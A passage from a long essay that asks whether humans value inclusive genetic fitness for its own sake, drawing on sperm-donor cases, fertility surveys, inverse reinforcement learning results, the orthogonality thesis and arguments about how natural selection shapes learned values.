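People also take deliberate steps to avoid having children. The United Nations estimates that about 966 million women, roughly half of all women aged 15 to 49, were using some form of contraception in 2021. A fitness maximiser might use contraception to space births so that each child did better, but it wouldn't stop at two children when it could support a third.

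The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says contraception fits a pattern in which people accept any technology that gives them more of what they like at the expense of their genetic fitness. This is too strong, because people also spend a great deal on fertility treatment, a technology that helps them have children. But even fertility patients rarely try to have as many children as they can. The figures on births and contraception are therefore strong evidence against the maximiser claim, but they do not rule out the partial-value claim, just as one woman's decision to stop at two children did not.

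### People with very many children

A few people have had far more children than this. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Jacob Cannell points to men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no money, and some who commit felonies to do it. TekhneMakre grants that a very few people may count as strongly pursuing IGF, including the most prolific sperm donors, the fertility doctor Donald Cline, women who freely choose to have about a dozen children, and Genghis Khan.

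Cline secretly inseminated patients in Indianapolis with his own sperm in the 1970s and 1980s, and DNA tests have identified more than 90 of the resulting children. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for misleading investigators and received a suspended sentence. According to court documents, he had told some of the children that he did it about fifty times and felt he was helping women who badly wanted a baby. He had an obvious motive to give that explanation, but he practised until 2009, and the known children were born decades earlier. Someone trying to maximise his number of descendants would have kept using his own sperm.

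Gwern, a commenter on Shoshannah Tekofsky's withdrawn essay *Deprecated*, wrote that none of the doctors like Cline he had read about seemed to have spent any money on having more offspring. They didn't bribe other doctors to use their sperm, or pay for a dozen surrogate pregnancies out of the few million dollars that a doctor can save in a lifetime. Another commenter wondered whether such doctors chose the profession for this purpose, as a maximiser would have, or just took advantage of an opportunity.

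Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch sperm donor, is a better candidate. In 2023 the District Court of The Hague banned him from donating to new parents, with a penalty of €100,000 for each breach. He had fathered at least 550 children, although Dutch guidelines allowed 25 per donor, and the court found that he had misled parents about the number. His lawyer said that he wanted to help people who couldn't otherwise conceive. A commenter under *Deprecated* had imagined that a real maximiser would fake whatever the banks required and donate as often as possible under a dozen identities. Meijer came close to this by using many clinics, private arrangements and deception. But he also appeared on YouTube under his own name, which made it easier for parents to share information about him, and a maximiser would have been more discreet. A man who enjoyed being wanted as a father might have behaved in much the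 same way as Meijer.

Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, said in 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children in 12 countries. By his account, he began donating sperm to help a friend, and continued because a clinic told him that good donors were scarce and that donating was a civic duty. A Moscow clinic later advertised that he would pay for the treatment of women who used his sperm. Donors are usually paid, but Durov would be paying, which is what Gwern had found missing in the doctors. Durov has also said that all his children will share his fortune equally. He has more than $10 billion, so each of about 100 children could inherit around $100 million. Someone trying to maximise his number of descendants would have left the children enough to raise large families and spent the rest on thousands more births.

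Elon Musk had at least 14 known children by 2025, and has called a collapsing birth rate the biggest danger facing civilisation. If that is why he has children, they are partly a means of sustaining civilisation, and other people's children would serve that purpose equally well. Cannell describes him as on course for a very high IGF without consciously aiming at it. TekhneMakre replies that Musk obviously isn't trying hard, and asks how many sperm donations he could make if he were. At $200,000 each, 10,000 surrogate pregnancies would cost $2 billion, less than 1% of his fortune. TekhneMakre concedes that Musk and prolific kings suggest that something in people keeps track of how many offspring they have.

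The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that most tyrants didn't even try to have thousands of children. That standard is too high, since thousands is about the most a man could have had without modern medicine. Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, is among the most prolific fathers on record, and estimates for him range from under 900 to nearly 1,200. A fairer question is why so few rulers came close to his total when many could have. Rulers who did have hundreds of children also had many wives and concubines, so a taste for sex and status would explain the children as well as a desire for descendants would. The same is true of Genghis Khan. Geneticists reported in 2003 that about 8% of men across a large part of Asia carry a Y chromosome that may have spread through him and his male relatives, but this doesn't show that he wanted many descendants.

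Very large families are more common in some religious groups. Ultra-Orthodox women in Israel have about six and a half children each, and Amish families in North America are about as large. Many of these parents regard children as a blessing, or as a duty to God. A maximiser in such a group would follow its rules only as far as they raised his fitness. He might marry young and have ten children, but he would also donate sperm in secret. Devout parents generally obey even the rules that limit their reproduction, such as the ban on sex outside marriage. Their large families therefore suggest that not everyone prefers comfort to children, but aren't evidence that these parents want to spread their genes.

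### Why so little effort?

Some people may not know what they could do. In *University students' opinion on gamete donor identification regimes*, most of the 1,393 students considered themselves poorly informed about donation. Those in *Israeli students' perceptions regarding sperm donation* scored an average of 31 out of 100 on a short test about it. But ignorance is a weak defence of the maximiser claim, because someone who cared only about their IGF would soon look up the options, just as people who want a mortgage look up interest rates. It better explains why someone with a modest partial terminal value doesn't donate, since they might never think of it.

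Many countries limit the number of children or families per donor, and surrogacy is illegal or restricted in much of Europe. These laws help explain why nobody has 10,000 children, but not why so few people reach the legal limits.

Ben Pace put the historical limit at about 50 children per woman, or one every nine months. He suspected that with his surrogacy scheme many women could have 50 to 100, and a few of them tens of thousands. If people were maximisers, he said, rich women would pay poor ones to spend over half their lives pregnant, and the population might be 10 to 1,000 times larger. Another explanation for why people don't do this is the social backlash that Tekofsky expected against the scheme, along with the risk of legal punishment.

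Pace's top figure is unrealistic at present, because doctors usually collect only ten or twenty eggs at a time. But even 50 children would be a huge gain, and Tekofsky may well be right that a woman who had them openly would face a backlash. That backlash would come from people who find the plan repellent, and they probably wouldn't find it repellent if they thought the point of life was to have as many descendants as possible. So if backlash holds a few maximisers back, most other people aren't maximisers.

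Backlash also can't explain why people avoid the quieter options. A rich couple could have five children through surrogates without causing a scandal, and ordinary sperm donors seem to face little hostility. In the survey by Pennings and colleagues, 84.5% of the donors whose partners knew about the donation said the partner felt positive about it, though men who expected a bad reaction may have kept quiet or never donated. Tekofsky later wrote under *Deprecated* that she had assumed surrogacy was mostly illegal, and that learning otherwise made the doctors' failure to use it harder to explain.

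Shortsightedness might explain why people put off having children, since parents immediately have less money and sleep. It is a poor explanation for why men don't donate sperm, since a donor gets paid within months and may never have to do anything for the children.

Cannell argues instead that a brain running on about 20 watts can't work out the best way to raise its IGF and has to rely on rough proxies. That is no doubt true of finding the best strategy, but thinking of a sperm bank takes almost no computation, as a commenter under *Deprecated* points out, and people plan for pensions and careers decades ahead. A maximiser with limited computation would make mistakes about difficult questions, but it wouldn't miss easy opportunities year after year, or ignore them once someone had pointed them out.

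The remaining explanation is lack of interest, perhaps combined with some of the others. *Non-donors' attitudes towards sperm donation and their willingness to donate* (Provoost, Van Rompuy and Pennings, 2017) surveyed 1,012 male students who had never shown an interest in donating. Disapproval can't explain their reluctance, since 85.7% had a positive attitude to sperm donation but only 34.3% would consider donating themselves.

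Some people refuse to donate eggs or sperm because they do care about the genetic link. Whyte, Chan and colleagues asked over a thousand Australians, recruited through Facebook, why they had never donated (*Understanding the Reasons Why Men and Women Do Not Donate Gametes*, 2022). A 19-year-old woman disliked the thought of "a stranger walking around with my genetic code". Another woman, 34, worried that a biological child of hers might grow up without love and protection. Others would give eggs to a relative or a close friend but not to strangers.

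Whyte and colleagues classify the willingness to donate only within the family under "kin selection and inclusive fitness". This label is misleading because IGF doesn't depend on who raises the child, so a woman who turns down a stranger usually gives up as much of it as one who turns down her sister. These women seem to feel that a child with their genes would be partly theirs, and that they ought to know it or look after it. Because they can't do that for a stranger's child, they would rather it didn't exist. A fitness maximiser would want the child to exist because it would carry her genes.

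## What would show that reproduction is part of someone's values

A man who never applies to a sperm bank may not care at all about passing on his genes, or he may care somewhat but be shy, badly informed or prone to procrastinate. We explain people's behavior by guessing what they want and how well they pursue it, and we can usually adjust one guess to offset a change in the other. If we assume this man makes more mistakes, we can also assume he cares more about passing on his genes and still explain his behavior.

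### The same choices fit many sets of values

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods economists and computer scientists use to work out what people value from what they choose. Researchers usually assume that people pursue what they want rationally, and then search for the values that best explain their choices. For example, one team estimated Danish car owners' preferences from the choices they made under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and used the estimates to predict what would happen under a lower tax. But in both fields, several sets of values can explain the same choices equally well, which Rawat and Rust call the identification problem.

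Suppose a woman is deciding whether to try for a baby. On one account of her values, a pregnancy is worth nothing in itself and a birth is worth 10. On another, becoming pregnant is worth 6, a birth adds 4, and a miscarriage subtracts 6. Both accounts give a total of 10 for a pregnancy that ends in a birth and 0 for one that ends in a miscarriage. She will therefore make the same choices whether she wants pregnancy only as a means, as on the first account, or partly for its own sake, as on the second.

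*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem that even if we know how an agent's actions affect the world and have unlimited records of its choices, we can't detect value that shifts between the stages of a process in this way. Analysts often get a single answer by assuming they already know the value of one option in each situation, but then the assumption, not the agent's choices, makes the answer unique.

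### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

So far we have assumed that people choose rationally, apart from random lapses. Real people also make systematic mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is then much worse. Their argument goes like this:

1. Write down what a person would do in every situation they could face. This is the person's policy. Assume that we know all of it, so that watching them for longer would teach us nothing.
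2. Split the policy into two parts: the person's values, and a "planner", which is whatever turns those values into actions, with all its skill and all its biases.
3. Choose any values you like. Some planner would turn them into this person's behaviour, even if it is only a planner that ignores the values and produces the behaviour regardless. The policy therefore rules out no values at all.
4. Try to narrow things down by preferring the simplest pair of values and planner. This fails because some absurd pairs are among the simplest. We can write them down by copying out the policy and adding a line or two.
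5. Now reverse both parts of a sensible pair, so that the person wants the opposite and does the opposite of what would achieve it. The behaviour is the same, and the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

The table applies this to a father of two who spends most evenings with his children and has never thought of donating sperm.

| What he wants | How he turns it into action |
|---|---|
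| His children's company and a comfortable life | Fairly sensibly |
| The highest possible IGF and nothing else | Badly, nearly always ending up with fewer descendants than he could have |
| To avoid his children and be uncomfortable | By reliably doing the opposite of what would achieve this |
| Nothing | He would act this way whatever he wanted |
| To do, at each moment, exactly what he does | Perfectly |

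Armstrong and Mindermann prove that accounts like the last two are among the simplest, if we write them in a reasonable language. They argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account is more complicated, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, can change what they will pay for goods. This effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a shopper would have to include the difference.

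More thought experiments won't solve this problem, because a policy covers every situation and so already includes what the father would answer if someone offered to tile the universe with his DNA. We need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, that we can't get from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about what others want, and so must share some of these assumptions.

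One possible assumption is that our apparent biases are good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced, and we could work out our values from there. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. Even someone less certain couldn't use this method to test the maximiser claim, because it would presuppose something close to that claim.

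We can reject the maximiser claim with a much weaker assumption, that people who care enormously about something will usually take an easy opportunity to get it once they understand it. Viliam, a commenter under *Deprecated*, imagines a man of average intelligence who turns into a fitness maximiser. The man might spend his nights looking for unprotected sex because he hadn't thought of anything better. But if someone told him that a sperm clinic would give him far more babies, he would give up sex at once and save his sperm. Viliam would call this man a maximiser despite his poor planning. The father in the table is different, because hearing about sperm banks wouldn't change what he did.

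This assumption is less helpful if someone cares only a little about their genes. People often neglect things they care about a little, such as writing to an old friend, even when it would be easy.

Putting a number on a small weight is even harder. If an agent doesn't decide as a method assumes, the method will still produce a definite set of values, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that these may not be the agent's own. The earlier limits on w for men who don't apply to sperm banks have this weakness, because they assume that the men have weighed the benefits of applying against the drawbacks.

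### Asking people, and asking yourself

In the comments under So8res's post, Martin Randall objected to the simpler test of asking people what they want, because a maximiser would lie. His example was the operation that removes your pleasure in beautiful sights. Agreeing to it would generally be bad for your fitness in our culture, he said, so we should expect maximisers to refuse like everyone else. He concluded that we can't find out what an intelligence is optimising for by asking what it would do in imaginary cases.

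If maximisers would deny being maximisers just as everyone else does, we learn nothing from a denial. An admission would be more informative, because the person would gain little by it. But Randall's objection explains only what maximisers would say. A maximiser who lied about its goal would still donate to a sperm bank, where hardly anyone need know, and most people who deny being maximisers don't do this.

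People also seem quite willing to answer milder questions. *‘Friendly allies in raising a child’* surveyed people looking online for someone to have and raise a child with. One of the reasons they could rate was "To pass on my genes", which men rated as more important than women did. In *Fertility preservation decision making amongst Australian transgender and non-binary adults*, 82 of 244 people said that being genetically related to their children was important and 162 said it wasn't, and neither answer seems shameful.

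Alex Flint, who suggested asking ourselves in private instead, added that our behaviour could in principle fit fitness maximising perfectly, and we might still find, on looking carefully, that we care about something else. Introspection has an advantage here, since someone who has turned down a chance to donate eggs can often remember what she was thinking about and whether the number of her descendants came into it. Viliam similarly considered a pill that would make healthy food delicious. He would take it to lose weight and live longer, and he noticed that he hadn't thought about having more children, which should have been his first thought if he cared about nothing else.

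But people can be wrong about their own motives. PashaKamyshev, a commenter under So8res's post, thinks that people looking for a partner enjoy art partly because it helps them find a mate, and that they hide this from themselves. He says this became fairly obvious in his own case after he had a child. If he is right, his earlier introspection misled him. But he may instead have picked up a theory about evolution and reinterpreted his memories to fit it. More introspection wouldn't tell him which happened.

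Answers can also depend on how someone asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. In another study they cite, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

Flint says we have "too many degrees of freedom" in explaining our behaviour, so we can interpret almost any life as devoted to almost any goal, and believing the interpretation can make it partly true. His example is people who wrongly believe when young that they ultimately value money, and who act more and more as if it were true as they get older. Someone who spent years describing themselves as a fitness maximiser might likewise come to want descendants for their own sake. That would be a real terminal value, but it wouldn't show that they had it when they started, or that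 other people have it.

Introspection is useful for noticing which considerations come to mind, but it is much less reliable for telling why a consideration matters to us, or whether it matters slightly or not at all.

### Conditions for a positive finding

Suppose someone says they want to spread their genes for its own sake. We can look for a pattern of preferences that would be hard to explain any other way, although neither their behaviour nor their word can prove the claim.

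If reproduction is part of someone's values, they must care whether they have genetic descendants, not only whether they believe they do. A man who only likes to think of himself as a father of many would get as much pleasure from a forged letter from a clinic as from a real one. We should therefore ask him whether he cares about having a genetic child he will never hear about. The fathers in *Gay fathers’ motivations for and feelings about surrogacy* included 35 genetic fathers, 32 non-genetic fathers and 5 who didn't know which they were. One of those 5 men can't be enjoying the knowledge that the child is genetically his. If he had decided never to find out and still hoped that it was, he would seem to care about the fact itself.

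Next, we have to rule out other things people value that could explain the preference. One man in *Single fathers' experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy* said he just wanted the child "to be mine", which could refer to genes, legal rights or a close bond. In *Views of male childhood cancer survivors on fertility preservation and restoration*, four of the five men interviewed strongly favoured a biological child if they could have one. They wanted to recognise themselves and their families in the child, and to continue the family name, which an adopted child could also do. Many people in the Austrian survey *Worlds apart or two sides of the same coin?* said they would feel responsible for a child born from their donation and would want to know how it was doing. That sense of responsibility could make someone care about an unknown genetic child without wanting their genes to spread.

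A sceptic can always suggest another good that the man might want instead. Randall complained that the theory in *Thou Art Godshatter*, that we have a great many small inherited drives, is flexible enough to predict anything. He also thought it didn't explain well why someone would help strangers by donating sperm and not by buying bed nets. To keep the test fair, anyone who suggests another good should describe an offer that would provide it without the genes. If the man says he wants a child who looks like him, we offer him a donor who looks like him. Each time he turns down such an offer and still wants a genetic child, it becomes less likely that he wants something else.

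Someone who values spreading his genes should also prefer more descendants to fewer, at least over some range. A man who wants one genetic child but is indifferent to a second, even one he would never have to meet or support, may value having a child of his own, but he doesn't seem to value spreading his genes. Someone who values inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) should also care about relatives' children in proportion to relatedness. Women who refuse to donate eggs because they care about the genetic link would fail this condition.

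He should be willing to give up other things he wants, since it's easy to call something important. In the Australian survey, 71% of those who had preserved their fertility, such as by storing eggs or sperm, said that genetic relatedness was important, compared with 31% of those who hadn't. This suggests that people who say the link matters are more likely to act on it. However, judging from the percentages, only about fifteen people in the comparison had preserved their fertility, and some may have come to value the link more because of the effort they had made.

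PashaKamyshev would consider a larger sacrifice, giving up his enjoyment of sights for ten more children, if his wife could have them painlessly and the children had enough money for a good start. But this offer includes much more than genes. We would learn more by asking whether he would make the same trade for ten genetic children born to strangers.

Choice experiments, like the earlier one with Dutch and Belgian patients, can put a price on each feature of an offer. In *Patient Willingness‐To‐Pay and Preferences for Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy*, couples in Japan chose between imaginary packages for testing embryos. On average, women would pay about 84,000 yen for each additional embryo submitted for testing, and men about 87,000 yen. They would also pay around 7,000 yen for one more minute of explanation about the test. Presumably nobody wants a minute of explanation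 for its own sake, so people's willingness to pay for something shows that they want it, but not that they want it as an end in itself.

Finally, the preference should persist after the person has accurate information and has reflected on it. Some people think of their descendants as a continuation of themselves, and may not know that a descendant ten generations later will carry only about a thousandth of their genome on average. If a man loses interest when he learns this, he probably wanted something else, such as a kind of survival. We should also ask him again later, with the questions in a different order, and after he has heard the best arguments on both sides. A change of mind would make his first answer less reliable, but it wouldn't prove that he never had the value, because people can come to reject things they once wanted for their own sake.

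### Paying for a child you have never met

An example with invented amounts shows how to measure what a genetic tie alone adds to the amount someone would pay to save a child. Daniel has €100,000 in savings. A baby he has never met will die without an expensive treatment. With it, the child will live a long and good life and have an average number of children. We ask what is the most Daniel would pay for the treatment in each of eight versions, which differ in whether the child is genetically his, whether he will believe that it is, and whether he will raise it.

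Daniel knows all the facts when he decides. He then forgets the decision and lives the rest of his life with the belief given in the table. Otherwise he couldn't decide how much to pay for a child who is his but who he will believe isn't.

| Who raises the child, and what Daniel will believe | Not genetically his | Genetically his | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people; he believes it isn't his | €1,000 | €2,500 | €1,500 |
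| Other people; he believes it is his | €4,500 | €7,000 | €2,500 |
| Daniel; he believes it isn't his | €50,000 | €49,000 | −€1,000 |
| Daniel; he believes it is his | €55,000 | €60,000 | €5,000 |

The differences vary because Daniel dislikes being wrong about who his children are, especially if he lives with them. When he will believe the child isn't his, this dislike lowers the amount in the "genetically his" column. When he will believe it is his, it lowers the amount in the other column. If he dislikes the two errors equally, their effects cancel when we average the differences. The average is €2,000 whether he or other people raise the child, so the genes alone are worth €2,000 to him.

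People who choose between adoption and fertility treatment don't face all eight versions. They usually know whether the child will be genetically theirs, and they will raise it either way. For Daniel, this is a choice between €50,000 and €60,000. Of the €10,000 difference, €2,000 is for the genes and €8,000 is for believing that the child is his. If we took the whole difference as the value of spreading his genes, we would overestimate it fivefold.

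A court's valuation of the genetic link can mislead us in a similar way. In the Singapore mix-up case, a woman's clinic used a stranger's sperm instead of her husband's. Choo (2015), the High Court judge, rejected her claim for the cost of raising the child. The Court of Appeal agreed, but awarded her 30% of that cost as damages for lost "genetic affinity". The child was still genetically hers, so the award can't be a price for spreading her own genes.

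The three claims predict different patterns in Daniel's table. If the proxies-only claim were true of him, a genetic link would add nothing on average to the amount he would pay, however much he would pay to raise a child or to believe that it was his. A fitness maximiser would pay nothing for a child that wasn't genetically its own. For one that was, it would pay up to the point where it could get more descendants by spending the money elsewhere, and it would care about belief and upbringing only if they affected how many descendants it had. Daniel's amounts fit the partial-value claim. A child adds 1 to his F, so on these figures his w is worth €2,000.

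We still have to check why Daniel would pay the €2,000. Suppose he has an identical twin, separated from him at birth, whom he will never meet. The twin's children are as closely related to Daniel as his own, but he had no part in bringing them into the world. If he would pay €2,000 extra for his own unknown child and nothing extra for his twin's, he is probably paying out of a sense of responsibility rather than to spread his genes.

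We should also vary the number of children. Suppose the genes add €2,000 for one unknown child, €4,000 for two, €8,000 for five, and still €8,000 for ten. Then Daniel values additional descendants until he has about five. If the genes add €2,000 whether there is one child or ten, he wants at least one genetic child but doesn't mind how many.

Comparing the columns also reduces the effect of Daniel's mistakes. If he overstates every amount by half, the genes will seem to be worth €3,000 instead of €2,000, but if they were worth nothing to him, they would still come out at zero. An error that affects only one column would be more serious. If he assumed that a child with his genes is bound to be happier, we would have to correct him and ask again.

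Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies here. Someone could say that Daniel doesn't value his genes at all and merely has a compulsion to overpay for children who carry them. But this compulsion would have to respond to the number of children, extend to his twin's children, persist when he will never hear of the children, and remain after he reflects on it. There would then be little reason to call it a compulsion rather than a value.

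### Tekofsky's bloodline

Shoshannah Tekofsky comes closer to meeting these conditions than most people who have written on the subject. In a comment on So8res's post, she called herself "fairly close to an IGF optimizer". In *Deprecated* and her replies to comments on it, she explained that she had felt like part of an "intergenerational organism" since her first pregnancy, and that she found this disorienting. Her own survival and flourishing now feel secondary to those of the bloodline.

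She wouldn't mind her children moving to silicon as long as the information in the genome continued, but she would mind a break in the line. This suggests that she cares about whether the line continues and not only about her children's company. However, she doesn't discuss descendants she would never hear of, so we don't know whether she cares about the line itself or only about being able to think of herself as belonging to it.

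TekhneMakre's reply in the comments is the best evidence about the source of the feeling. He wrote that a maximiser would have cared in the same way before the pregnancy, though only about an eighth as much about her cousins and a sixteenth as much about their children. Because something changed when she became pregnant, he thinks the feeling looks like an inherited disposition to care for one's own children. He adds that she presumably cares about her children mostly for their own sake, and that the evolutionary explanation for this disposition isn't her reason for caring.

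This is convincing evidence against the maximiser claim. It is less decisive against the partial-value claim, because pregnancy could have given her a new terminal value. But a new terminal value for IGF should also have made her care at least a little more about her cousins' children, and she mentions no such change. Her indifference to her genes for poor eyesight also suggests that she doesn't value IGF for its own sake.

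Her readiness to make sacrifices is harder to judge. She turned down Soares's offer to kill her and use her atoms to raise her IGF, and admitted that this made her "a bit of a mediocre IGF optimizer". Her refusal may still be consistent with putting the bloodline first, because she has living children who would lose their mother, and someone who mainly wants a line to continue may not think a huge number of extra descendants is worth dying for. She also says she wouldn't do everything possible to maximise the number of copies of her genes in the next generation, but we don't know how much she would give up for a few more.

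She withdrew the essay's main claim but not her description of what she felt. One commenter suggested that she might have accurately described a different goal and mistaken it for IGF. This seems right, and she probably wants her family line to continue for its own sake, while also wanting other things.

Her case therefore counts against the maximiser claim. It gives the partial-value claim some support if fitness means the long survival of a lineage. If fitness means IGF, the proxies-only claim fits her better, with the bloodline as a proxy unusually close to fitness. To learn more, we could ask whether she would give something up to save a genetic grandchild nobody in the family would ever hear about, and whether she would give up anything extra to save a cousin's.

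## Whether an agent could have this goal, and what natural selection built instead

Shoshannah Tekofsky wanted something close to inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), though probably not IGF itself, and none of the most prolific fathers clearly wanted IGF either. Perhaps no mind could have this goal. Or perhaps one could, but natural selection tends to build minds that want other things.

### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

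The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends what he calls the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (his term for a terminal value). Intelligence here means skill at prediction and planning. One natural caveat is that a mind has to be able to represent its goal, so an ant couldn't want IGF. But if the thesis is right, a mind that understands Hamilton's rule could want above all else to raise its IGF, or to lower it, or it could not care either way.

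The thesis is plausible because the same knowledge serves many goals. Someone who knows which vaccine prevents the most infant deaths can use it because she loves her children or because she wants more descendants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the related point that a system can be very good at working out means to ends even when we can't tell what its ends are. This doesn't imply that all goals are equally easy to produce.

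The main objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is really good and want that instead. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes a version based on moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's nature. If moral realism is true, an artificial agent could discover these values and adopt them. It might then see that turning everyone into DNA is wrong and refuse to do it.

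The objection rules out a fitness maximiser only if moral truths exist, the agent discovers them, and the discovery moves it strongly enough to outweigh its interest in its genes. *Against Coercion* itself says that we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. People often do what they believe is wrong, so an agent might know that spreading its DNA was wrong and do it anyway. Even if moral knowledge always influenced what an agent wanted to some degree, IGF could still be a partial terminal value. It is also hard to see what moral truth would forbid wanting descendants when nobody suffers for it.

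*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis on different grounds. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to meet organisms' needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and an intelligence devoted to paperclips is highly unrealistic. But this is a claim about where intelligence comes from, and people have since used theirs for number theory and chess problems, which their ancestors didn't need. And if evolved minds do have values centred on survival, they should be much more likely to want to reproduce than to want paperclips.

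*Thou Art Godshatter* argues that a pure maximiser would not have to limit itself to investigating what it already had a reason to investigate, and so could make discoveries that nobody could have foreseen. If it knew that people who explore without a particular purpose tend to do better in the long run, it would explore that way too. The essay concedes that such an agent would need a great deal of knowledge. Biologists have only recently understood how favours between non-relatives or costly displays affect reproduction, and Yudkowsky thinks an agent that set out to maximise its fitness without knowing such things would fail badly.

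### Which DNA, and what counts as a copy

Suppose an engineer wants to build a machine that spreads her DNA. She has to specify whose DNA it should spread, because the machine has no genome of its own. If she gives it a file of her DNA sequence, her identical twin's children will count as much as hers. If she programs it to spread "the owner's DNA", it will spread the buyer's DNA after she sells it. If a doctor later corrects a faulty gene in her cells, she has to specify whether the machine should spread the old version or the new one.

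The machine then needs a rule for recognising a copy. If it accepts only exact matches, no child will qualify, since each child carries only half of each parent's genome and has about 60 or 70 new mutations. Most of the engineer's own cells would fail too, because cells pick up mutations throughout life. But a looser rule that accepts any genome 99% the same as hers would probably count all eight billion living people, since a typical person's genome differs from the standard reference genome by about 0.6%.

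IGF avoids this problem by counting only the variants that differ between people, but the engineer then has to decide whether matching variants in strangers count. Hundreds of millions of people have the common variant for blue eyes. If she has it too, a machine that counts matching variants wherever they occur would assign some value to a blue-eyed stranger's children. If it counts only copies inherited from a recent common ancestor, which is closer to what Hamilton meant by relatedness, it would assign them almost none. She also has to decide whether copies count once or for as long as they last. A machine that counted every copy ever made could keep building the same molecule and taking it apart.

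Some people would care more about what their genes do than about the sequence. A commenter called the gears to ascension wrote under So8res's post that they expect to eventually convert their genes into equivalent behaviours on a computer, and that they will have failed if any adaptations are lost. They also want to leave out whatever in the genome would harm its long-term survival. An engineer who wanted this would have to describe what each gene contributes to a person, which is much harder than supplying a file of the sequence.

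Even a precise instruction can stop making sense when the agent learns more about the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what the world contains. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal is defined only for states of the old model, so the agent can't use it to compare states of the new one.

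De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into the old state it most resembles, or into a set of probabilities over several old states. If U is the old value function and φ is the translation, the agent values a new state s at the average of U over φ(s). To find φ, he adds a translation in the other direction and looks for the pair that makes the two models agree as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's result there, and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict the same observations.

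He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns there are five. The best translation from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new model with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, as we would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and would take far too much computation for large ones.

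A wish for descendants can have the same problem. Someone in 1850 who wanted his blood to continue might have expected a descendant ten generations later to have about a thousandth of it. That is also the average share of his DNA she would inherit, but people inherit DNA in long stretches, so she has roughly an even chance of inheriting none. If she inherits none, his wish doesn't determine whether she counts, because he never imagined that someone could be descended from him without having any of his blood. De Blanc's method wouldn't help him much, since "my descendants" and "people with my DNA" both include all his children and grandchildren, the only descendants he was likely to meet.

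None of this makes the goal impossible. People want to keep their friends, even though they could also face hard questions if a friend were duplicated. The engineer has the harder task, because she has to answer these questions before she switches the machine on, while the man can wait until they come up.

### Why selection produced proxies

If a mind could want IGF for its own sake, we need another explanation for why people mostly want proxies. Quintin Pope, who writes about how AI systems and brains acquire values, gave one in the comments under So8res's post. He argues that genes build a brain with a way of learning and a set of rewards, such as pleasure in sweet food, and that the brain's values form as it learns rather than being contained in the genes. He also argues that selection acts on the result only by making some genes slightly more common in the next generation. In *Evolution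 provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which selection takes a single step.

Selection can therefore make people value IGF only through rewards that lead a learning brain to value it. Rewarding thoughts about IGF directly would require a way to detect them. Alex Turner explains in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* why this is hard, using the example of death. Each person learns the idea of death from experience, so it probably won't end up in the same place in every brain. If its location varies, genes can't specify in advance which cells to connect to fear. They can more easily connect fear to a loud noise or a sudden drop, which the senses detect directly.

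Turner's argument also bears on Soares's concession that selection would probably have produced any psychologically small change that greatly raised human fitness. Turner replied in the comments that selection can be unable to produce a change even when it is psychologically small. His example is making someone slightly more willing to cheat when they know of a good opportunity. You could describe this change to a psychologist in one sentence, but genes have no direct access to the person's knowledge of the opportunity.

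A commenter under *The heritability of human values* notes that humans have roughly 25,000 genes but 100 trillion connections between brain cells. The commenter guesses that describing our inherited rewards would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. This is a good reason to think that genes can't list all our desires, but a weaker reason to think they can't include this one, because Hamilton's rule fits on a single line. Turner's problem of finding the idea in the brain seems a more serious obstacle.

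Pope adds that ancestral people had no concept of IGF. Rewards that would have led them to value it if they had known about it therefore didn't change their behaviour, so selection couldn't favour those rewards. It would be an enormous coincidence if rewards that selection favoured for other reasons also made modern people value IGF as soon as they read about it. Pope compares this to landing a plane at a chosen airport when you can only change the shape of its fuselage before take-off and don't know where the airport is.

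His last point is that even a brain with a built-in reward for higher IGF would get very little training from it. A brain learns most easily when a reward follows soon after an action, as sweetness follows a bite of fruit. A person's choice of spouse affects how many grandchildren they have, but that effect appears decades later, after thousands of other decisions that also affected the number. Most people see only a few such results in a lifetime, and many are by then too old to use what they learn.

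### Payor's objection

James Payor disagreed that our ancestors lacked any such concept. He thinks they had a sense of the "multitude of my descendants" or the "power of my family". There is good evidence that the concept is old. In the Book of Genesis, God promises as a reward to make Abraham's descendants as numerous as the stars, which suggests that people at the time understood the idea of having many descendants and wanted them.

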